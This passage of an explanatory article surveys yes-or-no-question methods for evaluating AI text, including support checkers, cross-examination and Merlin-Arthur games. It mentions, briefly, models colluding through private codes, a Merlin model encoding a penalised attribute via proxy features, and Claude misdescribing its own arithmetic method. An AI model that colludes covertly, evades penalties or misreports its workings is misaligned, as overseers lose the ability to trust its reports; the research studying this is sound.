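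**Correcting with labelled examples.** Jain and colleagues used human labels to estimate each verifier's error rates. If a verifier accepts a share $a$ of all answers, the share that is actually right is

$$g = \frac{a - P(\text{yes} \mid \text{wrong})}{P(\text{yes} \mid \text{right}) - P(\text{yes} \mid \text{wrong})}$$

In the opening example, the verifier accepts 73% of answers, and the formula correctly gives (0.73 − 0.40)/(0.95 − 0.40), or 60%. Jain and colleagues fitted these rates for all 14 verifiers together, using labelled feedback from five generators. Their estimates of how much of a generator's feedback was valid were off by at most 1.2 percentage points. The worst single verifier was off by 17.6 points, and a majority vote by 4.8 even after they repaired missing data. Counting feedback as invalid whenever four of the 14 verifiers rejected it reduced the largest error to 2.8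 points, but choosing the number four also required labels.

The formula corrects the total but doesn't show which accepted answers are wrong. It also assumes that a verifier's error rates are the same for every generator, which won't hold if the verifier favours its own text.

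## Can yes-or-no questions show that a text has been understood?

Tests of understanding measure what a reader can do with a text. Someone who has understood a newspaper report on an election can say who won and what the reporter meant by "a narrow escape". Tests of language models measure the same two abilities by giving a reader only the text and asking it either to answer questions about the content or to work out what the writer meant to convey. The reader is usually a language model too, so a wrong answer can come from the writer, the reader or the question.

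### How much can an answer reveal?

As in Twenty Questions, $n$ yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most $2^n$ possibilities, so ten can distinguish at most 1,024. A report with 50 independent yes-or-no facts could have taken $2^{50}$ forms, and ten correct answers leave $2^{40}$ of them still possible.

A ten-question test therefore checks only a sample of a summary's facts. If a tenth of the facts are wrong, ten questions about randomly chosen facts will miss every error about 35% of the time, and twenty will do so about 12% of the time.

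An answer provides one bit of information, enough to halve the possibilities, only if "yes" and "no" were equally likely beforehand. If "yes" had probability $p$, the average information in bits is

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The entropy of a yes-or-no answer is 1 bit if both answers are equally likely ($p = 0.5$), 0.72 bits if one has probability $p = 0.8$, and 0 if one is certain ($p = 1$). Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, point out that a sender could therefore transmit predictable answers using less than one bit each.

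Predictable answers also weaken a comprehension test. A reader can pass without the text if the right answer is nearly always "yes", or if it already knows the subject. Asking whether Lima is the capital of Peru tests the reader's memory, whatever the text contains. A simple control is to ask the same questions without the text and count only the improvement over that score as evidence of understanding.

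### Answering questions from the text alone

*Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2025) traces this kind of test to 2019, when researchers turned the important names in a human-written summary into fill-in-the-blank questions. Later versions took their questions from the source document, the text being evaluated, or both. According to the survey, the approach needs good questions and a reader able to answer them.

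Raha, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Examination Framework*, use one language model for the whole procedure:

1. The model reads the source and writes ten questions whose correct answer is "yes", such as "Was turnout 61%?"
2. It reads only the summary, translation or note under test, and answers each question "yes", "no" or "I don't know".
3. The text's coverage score is 100 minus the percentage of "I don't know" replies. Its conformity score is 100 minus the percentage of "no" replies.

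If a summary produces six "yes" answers, one "no" and three "I don't knows", its coverage is 70 and its conformity 90. Each failed question also helps locate the problem, since "I don't know" suggests an omission and "no" a contradiction. The framework also checks questions drawn from the summary against the source, to find additions that the source doesn't support.

To test the method, Raha and colleagues compared failed questions with errors that experts had marked in Japanese translations. Failed questions matched 78% of the 852 errors that changed the meaning, but only 23% of the 2,316 that didn't. In news summaries with labelled factual errors, failed questions matched 66% of the 449 errors. They matched 86% of errors about people, places and other entities, but 34% of errors in what a pronoun or similar phrase refers to.

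These percentages give the share of errors that the questions found, but not the share of failed questions that were false alarms. The translation result also depends heavily on one model, DeepSeek-V3, which wrote the questions, answered them and decided which ones matched the experts' errors, so a misreading by that model could affect every stage.

The choice of questions adds some noise to the coverage score. For human translations into Japanese, the score's variance between repeated runs was 32.7 with three questions, 9.9 with ten and 8.3 with twenty, which is why Raha and colleagues settled on ten. The score also depends on the model that answers the questions. Five models gave different answers to about 2.5% of the questions about Japanese texts, but to 19% of those about texts in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia that is scarce in training data. A low score for a Tigrinya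 translation could easily result from the answering model's errors rather than from a poor translation.

Under the rule that every correct answer is "yes", a reader that always answers "yes" would give any text perfect coverage and conformity. Raha and colleagues defend the rule with an experiment in which the model wrote questions, then answered them again with the same document in view. When the model wrote only "yes" questions, the answer stayed the same for 99.4% of them. When it could also write questions with other answers, the answer stayed the same for only 22% of the "I don't know" questions, which is a good reason to drop them. The case against "no" questions is much weaker, since only 5.6% of those changed to "yes". Including a few would expose a reader that always answers "yes". *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* (2025) does this by prompting for at least one question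 whose answer is "no".

The test shows whether information from the source appears in the new text, but not whether the writer understood it. A "summary" that copied the whole article would score 100 on both coverage and conformity. Real summaries of news articles covered only 42% to 59% of the questions, mainly because a summary has to leave things out.

### Recovering what the writer meant

A question tests only the point it asks about. In another approach, a listener model tries to recover the whole message. This makes the test a signalling game in which the hidden fact is the speaker's intended message.

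The rational speech acts framework, a standard model of how people interpret words in context, describes this game with three players. The literal listener $L_0$ takes an utterance $u$ at face value and gives each possible meaning $s$ a probability. The pragmatic speaker $S_1$ prefers utterances that would lead the literal listener to the intended meaning. The pragmatic listener $L_1$ works out which meaning would have led such a speaker to choose those words. If all meanings are equally likely beforehand and all utterances take equal effort,

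$$S_1(u \mid s) = \frac{L_0(s \mid u)}{\sum_{u'} L_0(s \mid u')}, \qquad L_1(s \mid u) = \frac{S_1(u \mid s)}{\sum_{s'} S_1(u \mid s')}$$

*On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) applies these formulas to a party game. The speaker sees a number from 0 to 100 on a scale, such as hot to cold, and gives a short clue, which the listener uses to guess the number. When the number was 70, one person gave the clue "early winter", and other people's guesses averaged 76.3.

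Suppose the number can only be 70 or 100 and the clue can only be "early winter" or "Antarctica". The literal listener gives 70 a probability of 0.60 after "early winter" and 0.05 after "Antarctica". A speaker who means 70 therefore says "early winter" with probability 0.60/0.65, or 0.92. A speaker who means 100 says it with probability 0.40/1.35, or 0.30. On hearing "early winter", the pragmatic listener gives 70 a probability of 0.92/(0.92 + 0.30), or about 0.76. This is higher than the literal listener's 0.60 because a speaker who meant 100 would probably have said "Antarctica".

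The experiment had 100 such puzzles, with 40 human guesses for each. The strongest models, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, guessed almost as accurately as people did, even without writing out their reasoning. This is a more demanding test than a yes-or-no question, because identifying one of 101 equally likely numbers takes about 6.7 bits of information. Adding the rational speech acts calculation improved the clues the models gave but didn't make their guesses more accurate, possibly because strong models already make much of this inference when they read clues but not when they write them.

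In *reconstruction-based generation*, a listener helps to choose the text. Shen, Fried and colleagues (2019), in *Pragmatically Informative Text Generation*, tested it on restaurant descriptions. The speaker received a list of facts about a restaurant and proposed several descriptions. A separately trained listener estimated the original facts from each description alone. The final score combined the two models' probabilities:

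$$\text{score}(o \mid i) = L(i \mid o)^{\lambda}\; S_0(o \mid i)^{1-\lambda}$$

Here $i$ is the list of facts, $o$ is a description, $S_0$ is the speaker and $L$ is the listener. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the listener's result counts. Suppose the speaker gives a short description a probability of 0.02 and a fuller one 0.01, while the listener recovers the facts with a probability of 0.1 from the short description and 0.8 from the fuller one. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the scores are 0.045 and 0.089, so the fuller description ranks first.

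In one example, the speaker alone described a café called Fitzbillies as a family-friendly coffee shop near the river, leaving out its English food, low prices and top customer rating. The description chosen by the listener included all three. Across the test set, the method raised BLEU, a measure of overlap with human-written descriptions, from 66.5 to 68.6. Combining two speakers instead scored 65.9, so the gain didn't come simply from using a second model. On news summaries, the gains were only 0.2 to 0.4 points on a similar scale.

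BLEU measures wording, so it is only indirect evidence that a reader learns more. Shen and colleagues also counted how often each fact appeared in the text. Without the listener, the speaker stated whether a restaurant was family-friendly only about half the time. Adding the listener increased mentions of every kind of fact.

The speaker and listener both learned from human-written descriptions, which discourages a private code between them. But the listener can still fill in missing details using patterns from its training data. If nearly all the coffee shops in that data were cheap, it could correctly infer "cheap" from a description that never mentioned the price, even though a person new to the area could not.

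A model that is good at judging replies isn't necessarily good at writing them. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (2026) compares the two abilities on questions with a false assumption. An example would be "Why did Peru move its capital to Cusco?" Most models were much better at judging whether a reply accepted the false assumption than at rejecting it in their own replies.

### Models that define a concept but can't use it

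When asked to explain an ABAB rhyme scheme, GPT-4o correctly answered that alternate lines rhyme. It then completed a poem by pairing "out" with "soft", but said no when asked whether those words rhyme. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, named this pattern after the fake villages that a Russian minister is said to have built to impress Catherine the Great.

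Their definition starts from the way exams work for people. An interpretation $f$ of a concept labels every possible example or statement as valid or invalid, and $f^*$ is the correct interpretation. People misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has 5, 8 and 5 syllables, for instance, will get its definition wrong and write every haiku wrongly in the same way. A small set of questions can therefore expose every human misunderstanding. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a keystone set $S$:

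$$\text{if } f \text{ is a human interpretation and } f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S, \text{ then } f = f^*$$

A model has potemkin understanding if it answers every question in $S$ correctly but has the wrong interpretation. An exam written for people would not reveal this, because no person misunderstands in that way.

Seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of their definitions were correct. The researchers then tested whether the models could use the concepts they had defined correctly. When asked whether an example fitted the concept, the models were wrong about 27% of the time. They failed 40% of the time on each of two other tasks, writing an example to a specification and editing one.

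Another test checked whether models accept their own examples. Each model wrote either an example or a non-example of a concept, then judged it in a separate query. The non-examples were included so that a model could not do well by approving everything. GPT-4o contradicted itself 32% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 30%, but OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, did so less than 2% of the time. The average across nine models was 11%. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the newer models that Mancoridis and Hitzig tested rarely rejected their own valid examples.

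The published rates look higher because Mancoridis and colleagues doubled some of them so that random guessing would score 1. Their rate for judging examples is 0.55, and GPT-4o's self-contradiction score is 0.64. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a LessWrong forum post, argues that the doubling inflates the numbers. The post halves all the rates, including those for writing and editing. But Mancoridis and colleagues describe doubling only for tasks where guessing is right half the time, so the two 40% figures are probably correct as published.

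The post's better objection is that the experiment has no human comparison. Students often memorise definitions that they can't apply, so a correct definition may not show that a person understands the concept either. Mancoridis and colleagues partly address this by also requiring several correct judgements of examples. This stricter test was only modestly better at predicting the models' later success. That strengthens the result for models, but it doesn't show how many people would fail in the same way.

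Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, question the conclusion that there is nothing behind a model's apparent understanding. GPT-4o explained the rhyme scheme and recognised its mistake, so it had some of the relevant knowledge. They argue that a language model contains many partly separate mechanisms, and that the one needed for a task may be missing, inactive, misapplied or outweighed by others. The final answer doesn't show which of these happened.

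Research on models' internal workings supports this objection. A small model trained on Manhattan taxi routes sometimes gave directions that implied impossible streets, and the original researchers concluded that it had not learned the street map. Beckmann, Queloz and a colleague later recovered an accurate map from the model's internal activity and traced the errors to how the model tracked the taxi's position.

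Success can be just as misleading. When Claude added 36 and 59 and was then asked how it had done so, it described carrying the one, as children learn to do, but an analysis of its internal workings showed that it had used a different method. A correct explanation is therefore weak evidence of how a model will perform a task, although the potemkin results don't prove that the model lacks understanding.

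### Asking a stronger model ten questions

Yes-or-no questions can also help a model correct its own misunderstanding. Rinberg and colleagues tested this with two of Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models, the small Haiku and the large Opus:

1. Haiku tries to solve a problem.
2. It writes ten yes-or-no questions about its solution, such as whether it applied a tax to the right items.
3. Opus answers each question "yes" or "no".
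4. Haiku revises its solution using the ten answers.

The protocol can also run one question at a time, with a revision after each answer, but the main results come from asking all ten at once. Opus could refer to the correct solution when it answered, so the experiment tests how well Haiku can use reliable answers more than how much Opus knows.

After Opus answered ten yes-or-no questions from Haiku, Haiku solved 23% to 72% of the problems on easier tests that it had first got wrong and Opus had got right. On harder tests, it solved 7% to 38% of such problems. In a control, Haiku answered its own questions. In a third version, Opus both wrote and answered the questions.

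| Test | Problems | Haiku answers itself | Opus answers | Opus asks and answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 110 | 19.1% | 23.3% | 27.6% |
| Algebra | 85 | 28.6% | 27.5% | 31.0% |
| Geometry | 51 | 28.1% | 37.3% | 37.3% |
| Number theory | 12 | 66.7% | 72.2% | 63.9% |
| GPQA | 15 | 40.0% | 40.0% | 31.1% |
| AIME (competition maths) | 34 | 10.8% | 6.9% | 9.8% |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 44 | 36.4% | 37.9% | 51.5% |
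| Humanity's Last Exam | 206 | 6.5% | 7.9% | 13.1% |

Haiku recovered an average of 31.6% of the problems across the eight tests with Opus's answers, and 29.5% with its own. Opus's answers helped most clearly in geometry, where they raised the rate by 9.2 percentage points. On algebra and AIME, Haiku did slightly better with its own answers. The headline figure of 72% comes from only 12 number theory problems, where the difference between using Opus's answers and Haiku's own was less than one problem.

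The control may overstate what Haiku can do alone. Rinberg and colleagues describe it as the identical protocol with a different model answering, which leaves open whether Haiku could also see the correct solution in that role. Some recoveries would also have happened with a plain second attempt, because Haiku's answers vary between runs and the test includes only problems it got wrong the first time.

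The transcripts also suggest that much of the benefit comes from checking the work again. In 31% of the recoveries, Opus answered "yes" to every question and so pointed out no mistake, yet Haiku still changed a wrong solution to a right one. In another 37%, most answers were "yes" and one or two identified a misconception. For example, Haiku misread "10 times more" in one problem, and a single "no" corrected it.

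On AIME, the number of bits wasn't the main obstacle. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, and ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish 1,024 possibilities. Haiku could have asked whether the answer was above 499, then kept halving the range until one number remained. With accurate replies from Opus, which had the correct solution, this would have recovered every answer without any understanding of the mathematics. Haiku instead asked about its own approach and recovered 6.9% of the answers.

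Poor questions caused many of the failures. In one algebra problem, Haiku checked each step of a solution whose set-up was wrong, and Opus confirmed every step. On programming problems, Haiku asked about details such as type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, instead of the bug. Having Opus write the questions raised recovery on these problems from 37.9% to 51.5%. Asking 100 questions instead of ten brought only small and inconsistent gains across the tests.

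### Choosing questions for the hardest case

A good set of questions should work even when the answer is hard to find. *Game of Thought* (Cui, Ling and Ng, 2026) treats Twenty Questions as a contest in which one player picks an item from a known list and tries to make the questioning last as long as possible. The questioner tries to minimize the expected number of questions for whichever item takes longest to identify.

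Their simplest example has three items and three questions, each of which gets a "no" for exactly one item. If the questioner always starts with the same question, the opponent can pick an item that needs a second one. If the questioner chooses the first question at random, they have a one-in-three chance of identifying the item immediately, whatever the opponent picks. The expected number of questions falls from 2 to $\tfrac{1}{3} \times 1 + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 2$, or about 1.67.

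If any question can be asked, the best way to find one of $2^k$ items is to halve the list each time, which takes exactly $k$ questions. Real questions rarely split a list evenly. For example, "Do you have a fever?" may divide 100 diseases into very unequal groups. Cui and colleagues therefore have a language model propose three questions and sort the remaining items by their answers. They repeat this to look three questions ahead, then calculate an approximate equilibrium by reducing regret. The method draws its next question at random according to the equilibrium probabilities, then starts again with the items that remain.

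The table gives results with GPT-4.1. Each figure is the number of questions needed for the hardest item, and the figures for the equilibrium method are averages over ten games. "Information gain" is an earlier method that assumes all items are equally likely and chooses the question expected to give the most information.

| List | Ideal halving | Equilibrium method | Information gain | Model asks freely |
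|---|---|---|---|---|
| 136 common items | 7.1 | 10.2 | 11 | 13.8 |
| 128 items, mostly animals and dishes | 7.0 | 11.8 | 13 | 16.2 |
| 25 cat and dog breeds | 4.6 | 7.4 | 9 | 7.8 |
| 100 diseases | 6.6 | 12.2 | 13 | 16.8 |
| 59 car faults | 5.9 | 7.9 | 9 | 12.7 |

The equilibrium method needs 0.8 to 1.6 fewer questions than information gain. On the disease list, it improved the worst case while needing about the same number of questions on average. Cui and colleagues say it still needs two to three more questions than ideal halving, but in this table the gap ranges from 2.0 to 5.6. Most of the possible improvement would have to come from better questions.

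The advantage is larger when some items matter more than others, as when a doctor needs to identify a dangerous disease quickly. When each item's number of questions was multiplied by its importance, the equilibrium method's worst result was 16% to 34% lower than information gain's. The method still depended on which questions the language model proposed. When one breed mattered 100 times as much as the others, the best first question asked about that breed directly. The method reliably chose this question if the model had proposed it, but did much worse if the model hadn't.

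The same reasoning applies to testing a text. A fixed set of ten questions never checks the facts it leaves out, while choosing the questions at random gives every fact some chance of a check. But the calculations in *Game of Thought* assume that every answer is correct, which is unrealistic for a language model. Allowing for even one wrong answer makes the task considerably longer. With $q$ questions, each item could then produce $q+1$ different sets of replies, one with no mistake and $q$ with a single mistake. Identifying one of $N$ items with certainty therefore requires

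$$2^q \ge N(q+1)$$

For 128 items, this means at least 11 questions instead of seven.

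## Can yes-or-no questions show that a text is supported?

Checking whether a source supports a text also takes many yes-or-no answers, some of which will be wrong. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. A language model splits the text into short claims.
2. A search finds the passages of the source that bear on each claim.
3. A verifier reads each claim with its passages and answers the question "Does this source support this claim?"
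4. A rule combines the verdicts. It might give the percentage of claims that passed, or reject the whole text if any claim failed.

Suppose a newspaper reports that Maria Alvarez won a mayoral election with 52% of the vote and that turnout was 61%. A summary reads, "Maria Alvarez, a former teacher, won the election with 52% of the vote. Turnout was 64%."

| Claim | Newspaper report | Correct verdict |
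|---|---|---|
| Alvarez won the election | Same | Supported |
| She got 52% of the vote | Same | Supported |
| She used to be a teacher | No mention | Not supported |
| Turnout was 64% | 61% | Not supported |

Alvarez did once teach, so the third claim is true. The correct verdict is still "no", because the report doesn't mention her career. A verifier that already knew about her could easily answer "yes" by mistake. The summary scores 50%, and a rule that requires every claim to pass would reject it.

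### How errors add up

If a text has ten claims and each verdict has an independent 95% chance of being right, all ten verdicts will be right with probability $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. A rule that requires every claim to pass would therefore reject 40% of texts whose ten claims are all supported. If one of the ten claims were unsupported, the rule would reject the text 97% of the time, but 37% of the time at least one supported claim would be flagged too.

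A percentage score can be accurate even when individual verdicts are wrong, because opposite errors cancel. Suppose a source supports 80 of 100 claims, and the verifier wrongly rejects eight and wrongly accepts eight. The score is still 80%, although 16 verdicts are wrong. *LLMpedia*, which checks encyclopedia articles written by a language model, relies on this effect. But *LLMpedia* (2026) reports that when experts reviewed two samples of its verdicts, the number of supported claims changed by four out of 33 in one and three out of ten in the other, so the errors only partly cancelled.

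### Scoring biographies claim by claim

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) introduced the best-known measure of this kind in *FActScore*. They had three systems write biographies of 183 people and paid annotators to check every claim against Wikipedia. A biography's score is the share of its claims that Wikipedia supports, and a system's score is the average over its biographies, excluding refusals. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%.

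The biographies averaged 26 to 41 claims, depending on the system. About 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims, which is a good reason to judge each claim separately. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% to 16% as the people became more obscure.

The measure assumes that whether the source supports a claim is never debatable, that every claim matters equally and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Biographies and Wikipedia fit these assumptions fairly well, but a wrong award still lowers a biography's score as much as a wrong profession. The score also doesn't penalize omissions, so a system can raise it by writing less or by declining to write about obscure people, as ChatGPT did for 14% of requests.

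Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues built an automatic version that estimated the systems' scores with an error below 2%. A small error in a system's average score doesn't show that the individual verdicts are equally reliable. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source successor, keeps the same procedure and assumptions.

### Mistakes in splitting and searching

Splitting a text into claims can leave more than one fact in a single claim. *CREDENCE* (2026) gives the example of a sentence reporting both a $50 billion stimulus and a fall in unemployment to 3.8%. If the sentence stays whole, a verifier may accept it after finding evidence for only one half, an error that *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found repeatedly. A model asked to repair its own split can create new compound claims while fixing old ones.

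Claims can also end up too small. "It rose to 64%" can't be checked without knowing what rose. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) attributes some of these fragments to methods that force every claim into the same six slots: who, what, when, where, why and how. It tries varying the number of pieces with the claim and checking each piece again with the full claim as context.

Even a reasonable split gives the verifier more chances to make a mistake. *AtomCite* (2026) tests whether cited pages support claims about long documents. Splitting the claims and requiring every part to pass lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 1.8 points with models from three companies, though the smallest drop could have been chance. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting improved results when each part came with its own evidence and a reliable verdict. When the evidence was for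 the claim as a whole, or the verdicts were unreliable, splitting either didn't change the results or made them worse.

The search for evidence can also fail. Wikipedia's article on the newspaper *Românul* lists Zamfir Arbore among its staff, but the article on Arbore doesn't mention the job, so an annotator who read only that article marked the claim that he worked there as unsupported. Annotator mistakes, typically of this kind, made up three of the 30 PerplexityAI errors that Min and colleagues examined. Web searches can also return outdated pages, which matters for claims about prices or office-holders.

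### How good are current support checkers?

Unsupported claims are still common in 2026. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites an October test in which the company Vectara had models summarise documents. The latest models from four leading American developers had hallucination rates between 6.5% and 19.2%.

LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* is the main public test of support checkers. It combines 11 datasets of claims, documents and human labels. Checkers are scored on each dataset by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of supported claims a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects. A checker that always answers "yes" therefore scores 50%.

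As of mid-November 2026, the best single model on the leaderboard, Bespoke Labs' nimble-v4-max, averages 79.5%. Hobbs and Hinson's GauntletScore, which combines three models, also scores 79.5%. It asks two models about parts of each claim, then asks a third unless the first two are both confident that the source supports the claim. It counts evidence against a claim only if two models agree.

Hobbs and Hinson also compared GauntletScore with each of its models alone on a sample of 2,992 claims.

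| Checker | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 82.5% | 77.5% | 80.0% |
| Model A alone | 89.5% | 67.8% | 78.7% |
| Model B alone | 89.0% | 66.6% | 77.8% |
| Model C alone | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.6% |

The lead over Model C is small enough to be due to chance, and Hobbs and Hinson, whose company sells GauntletScore, draw no conclusion about which of the two is better. Combining models changed the mix of errors more than the total. The most useful result is that when Models A and B were both confident that a claim was supported, they were right 98.7% of the time, compared with 78% if they had called every claim supported. They were both confident about only 20% of the claims in the full test.

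These error rates make GauntletScore far less reliable than the 95% assumed earlier. If its errors were independent, it would accept every claim in a text with ten supported claims only 15% of the time. If 90% of a text's claims were supported, about 97% of the claims it accepted would be supported, but only a third of those it rejected would be unsupported. A rejection is therefore a reason for someone to check the claim rather than delete it.

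Results also vary by dataset, from 60% on answers to experts' questions to 91% on steps in models' reasoning. GauntletScore did best relative to other checkers on summaries of full-length news articles, where it scored 76.5% and the next best scored 70.1%. Splitting helped here, because eight of the 15 claims that GauntletScore got right and Model A got wrong depended on reading a long summary one sentence at a time, though the dataset has only 57 unsupported claims. On claims from Wikipedia, GauntletScore accepted 71% of the supported ones, compared with Model A's 88%, often because it rejected a fair paraphrase.

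### Do people agree with the verdicts?

Human labels are uncertain, which limits what any of these scores can mean. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) had two graduate students judge 200 claims from biographies. The students agreed with each other on 73% of the claims, and with the small model GPT-5-nano on about 77%. The model matched their labels about as well as another student would have, but that may just mean the task was unclear.

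*Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) reports higher agreement. Gemini 3 Flash's verdicts matched one annotator's on 90% of claims and another's on 95%. GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that the first annotator accepted, mostly borderline cases where the model applied a stricter standard for overstatement.

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reports an audit of 300 claims. Where the annotators agreed with each other, they confirmed 97% of the "supported" verdicts from VeriScore, an automatic method that uses web searches, but only 65% of the "unsupported" ones. For verdicts based on Wikipedia, they confirmed 76% of the "supported" and 78% of the "unsupported" ones. The audit used a balanced sample, so these percentages don't apply directly to ordinary text, but they give another reason to check rejected claims by hand.

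### Cross-examination without a source

When no source is available, a verifier can look for contradictions in what the generator writes about its own claim. Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023), in *LM vs LM*, modelled this on the cross-examination of a witness:

1. An examiner model receives a claim and writes questions about it.
2. The model that made the claim answers them, and the examiner can ask follow-up questions for up to five rounds.
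3. The examiner decides whether the claim is correct.

In one example, a model generates the claim that Hera is the Greek god of marriage. When the examiner asks who the Greek god of marriage is, the model answers Hymenaeus, so the examiner rejects the claim. Some of the examiner's questions are yes-or-no and others are open-ended. Chain-of-verification, described earlier, also involves asking questions about a draft, but it uses the answers to rewrite the draft.

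The same model can play both roles, and the table gives results for GPT-3 questioning itself on four sets of factual questions. The scores are F1, which combines the share of rejected claims that are wrong with the share of wrong claims that the examiner rejects. "Best simpler method" is the highest score from asking the model whether it is sure, letting it answer "I don't know", or using the probability of its answer. The "reject everything" column follows from the share of GPT-3's claims that were wrong.

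| Questions | Reject everything | Best simpler method | One examination | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 33.6 | 56.2 | 74.1 | 79.3 |
| TriviaQA | 41.0 | 60.1 | 72.1 | 77.2 |
| Natural Questions | 66.6 | 63.4 | 68.5 | 78.0 |
| PopQA | 71.9 | 64.9 | 72.2 | 76.4 |

Cross-examination is clearly useful on LAMA and TriviaQA, where most of GPT-3's claims were right, but on PopQA, where most were wrong, a single examination scores hardly better than rejecting every claim. Follow-up questions may add little to the score on Natural Questions. Cohen and colleagues stress their value because the score falls from 78.0 to 68.3 without them, but a single examination with them scores only 68.5. If the version without them was also a single examination, nearly all of the difference came from repeating the examination and taking a vote.

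The method can't detect a falsehood that the model repeats consistently. In one example, GPT-3 or ChatGPT generated the false claim that an octahedron has eight vertices, when it has six. When asked for the number of vertices, the model again answered eight and added that three edges meet at each one. In a sample of examinations, the model gave at least one wrong answer in about 80% of the cases where the examiner accepted a false claim, compared with 14% of the cases where the claim was true. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the model had learned a set of false facts that fit together.

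Later methods look for the same kind of instability in other ways. *Beyond In-Domain Detection* (2026) continues the conversation after the first answer and checks for reversals. In one case, a model wrongly named *The Book of Mormon* as a musical about L. Ron Hubbard, briefly gave the right title, then went back to its mistake. *Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency* (2025) compares passages across different models, which can expose an error that only one of them makes but not one they share. The measurements described earlier show that shared errors are common.

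Checking answers against a source can reveal a falsehood that a model repeats consistently. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) compared ways of detecting errors in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's answers about scientists. MiniCheck, a small support checker that could read the scientists' profiles, ranked right answers above wrong ones 81% of the time. SelfCheckGPT, which compares a model's repeated answers, did so 58% of the time, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. Some systems search for outside evidence only when a model's answers disagree. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) describes one that compares answers across languages or models. This reduces the number of searches, but a falsehood repeated in every answer would never trigger one.

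### Helpful and misleading evidence

Even when the right passage has been found, a model may answer from memory or from a detail that has nothing to do with the question. Merlin-Arthur protocols test whether the model used the passage by changing which evidence it can see. They come from the theory of interactive proofs, which is about how a verifier can check a claim with help from someone it can't trust.

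*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to programs that sort images and other data into two classes. Merlin selects part of an image to help Arthur, the verifier, choose the right class, while Morgana selects a part to make him choose the wrong one. Arthur isn't told who made the selection, and can answer "don't know".

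Without Morgana, Merlin and Arthur can collude. Suppose sea is as common in pictures of boats as in pictures of islands, and so is sky. Merlin could send a patch of sea for every boat and a patch of sky for every island, and Arthur would always be right, although neither patch is evidence of what the picture shows. This is the same kind of private code as using "Nairobi" to signal "correct" in the consensus game. Morgana can fool Arthur by sending a patch of sky from a picture of a boat. It is then better for Arthur to answer "don't know" to both patches, so Merlin has to send part of the boat.

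Wäldchen and colleagues tested this on census data with a classifier trained to accept only men. When they penalised Merlin for revealing a person's sex, it signalled "man" by sending the person's education and "woman" by sending their working hours. Once Arthur also had to resist Morgana, Merlin either revealed the person's sex despite the penalty or could no longer communicate it, and accuracy fell to 45%.

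*Bounding Hallucinations* (Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues, 2025) extended the game to retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system finds documents and a language model answers from them. Parcalabescu's later article about the same work, also titled *Bounding Hallucinations*, gives the example of a buyer who reports a defect by signed letter 15 working days after finding it, when the contract allows ten. Merlin keeps the clause with the deadline. Morgana hides it and leaves another clause, which requires notice in writing. From Morgana's version, a careless model would answer that the notice is valid because it was in writing. Arthur should answer that the contract, as shown, doesn't settle whether the notice is valid.

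To choose what to hide, the method blocks one sentence at a time and measures how Arthur's probabilities change. Merlin hides the sentences whose removal leaves the right answer most likely, and Morgana hides those whose removal makes a wrong answer most likely. In the main experiments, each hides 60% of the text. Training rewards Arthur for the right answer on the original text and on Merlin's version. On Morgana's version, it rewards either the right answer or a refusal.

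Completeness is how often Arthur answers correctly with Merlin's version, and soundness is how often it does not answer wrongly with Morgana's. The table gives averages for three small models, two Llama and one Qwen, with 1 to 4 billion parameters. Deiseroth and colleagues measure both rates only on questions the model answers correctly from the original text.

| Questions | Accuracy: ordinary training | With the game | Completeness: ordinary training | With the game | Soundness: ordinary training | With the game |
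|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 78.0% | 77.3% | 99.0% | 97.0% | 82.0% | 97.0% |
| HotpotQA | 82.7% | 85.0% | 98.7% | 92.3% | 26.0% | 91.3% |
| TriviaQA | 60.3% | 60.7% | 98.3% | 99.7% | 92.7% | 89.7% |

Soundness improved greatly on HotpotQA because that dataset has no unanswerable questions, so ordinary training never shows the model when to refuse, while Morgana creates unanswerable cases automatically. On TriviaQA, the game made soundness slightly worse. Deiseroth and colleagues didn't compare the game with the simpler method of deleting the sentence that contains the answer and training the model to refuse, so it's unclear how much choosing the sentences adversarially helps.

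Parcalabescu also reports a test on 100 questions about the planning file for a German hydrogen pipeline. The file didn't settle 22 of them. A 30-billion-parameter model trained with the game recognised 20 of those as unsettled, compared with 11 for the same model without the game, 16 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6 for Claude Opus 5. The game-trained model gave five wrong verdicts in all, while Opus 4.8, the most accurate system overall, gave 15. A model that refused every question would have recognised all 22 and given no wrong verdicts, so these figures depend on how readily a model refuses as well as how well it judges the questions.

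### What the guarantee assumes

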